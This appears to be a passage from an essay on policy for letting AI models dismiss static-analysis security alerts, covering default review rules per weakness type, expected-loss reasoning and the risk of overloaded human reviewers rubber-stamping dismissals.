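| Timeout or "unsure" | Alert stays open | Alert stays open | Alert stays open |
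| Who can close it | Two people, the first of whom judges before seeing the verdict | One person, or a written rule for a named use | Nobody, it stays hidden until the verdict expires |
| Expiry | When the cited code changes, or after six months | When the use changes, or after a year | At the next release |
| Blocks a merge | Until people close it | Only in code for logins or payments | Only if attackers are known to exploit the flaw |

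Models rarely missed SQL injection in the OWASP tests, but the rule for it is strict because the possible loss is large and those results may not carry over to real code. Suppose the model rates the alert where input passes through `clean()` as 92% likely to be false. The alert moves down the queue but still blocks the merge. The first reviewer opens `clean()`, sees that it removes only HTML tags, and keeps the alert. A policy that closed everything above 80% would have closed this alert without review.

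**Weak hashing.** Xiong and Zhang's agent missed most of these cases, so the model should not decide whether an alert is false. It can still save time by checking what the program uses the hash for. If the hash only names temporary files, a person can dismiss the alert in seconds, and a written rule can cover the rest of that directory. If the program hashes passwords, the flaw is real. Replacing the hash function is often the quickest response, although it takes more work if the program has already stored hashes from the old function.

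**Unreachable dependency.** If Claude Opus 4.6 makes errors at the rates reported in *VEX-Bench*, and 8% of alerts are real, as in the sample Zhou and colleagues checked, about 1.2% of its dismissals would be wrong. Dismissal would be worthwhile if the expected loss from a wrong dismissal were below about $1,400. But the model's miss rate is uncertain, and if it is 35%, the upper end of its range, that limit falls to about $500. Hiding the alert until the next release is a reasonable compromise. In the Pillow example, the release that lets users enter their own formulas would trigger a new check, which should find the call to `ImageMath.eval` and return the alert to the queue.

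Existing rules can stay alongside this policy if someone has checked what they cover. GitHub's rule for low-impact development packages is fairly safe. Its rule for malware alerts is meant for companies whose internal package shares a name with a malicious public one, but it would also dismiss the alert if a developer added the malicious package itself, so GitHub is right to leave it off by default.

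### The case for stricter defaults

Developers will complain if the default is too strict, and the team can then relax it, but they won't complain if it is too loose. This is a reason to start with a strict default and relax it for one type of weakness at a time as labelled alerts come in.

Starting with a strict default also gives a team data for choosing a better setting later. People review alerts that the model would have closed, and each review adds a label, provided the reviewer judged the code before seeing the model's verdict. A team that lets the model close those alerts from the first day gets no labels for them unless it audits them.

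### The case for looser defaults, and overwhelmed reviewers

Strict rules work only if people have time to follow them. In the earlier quarterly example, the model dismissed 2,000 alerts. If two people each spent ten minutes reviewing every dismissal, the reviews would take 667 hours, more than one person works in a quarter. GitHub warns that its approval step can cause friction and tells organisations to have enough security managers to review requests regularly.

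If reviewers don't keep up, dismissal requests pile up while developers wait to merge. Some requests may never get an answer, and GitHub has an "expired" status as well as "approved" and "denied". Reviewers under pressure may also approve requests in bulk. That could be worse than letting the model close the alerts, because the record then shows a human decision even though nobody read the code. An auditor may trust that decision, and the triage system may store it as a precedent.

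Open-source maintainers, who often work unpaid, already face this problem. In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, a Help Net Security interview with Peter Stöckli of GitHub's security team, Zorz (2026) describes them as overwhelmed by low-quality AI bug reports. Stöckli says that a person validates every report before the team sends it and that each one includes a working demonstration of the flaw. He believes this contributes to 95% of the reports leading to a fix.

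In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Few maintainers could have worked through the raw list, so heavy filtering was clearly better than none. But the count of 99 doesn't show how many real flaws the filter removed.

An overloaded team should therefore narrow the strict rules instead of asking reviewers to work faster. Only 300 of the 2,000 dismissals in the example were high-severity injection alerts, and two reviews of each would take 100 hours. If the team has 60 hours, it can review all 300 once and spend the remaining ten hours on second reviews of the 60 alerts in its most exposed code. It can leave the other 1,700 hidden but open and send a random sample of them to the auditors.
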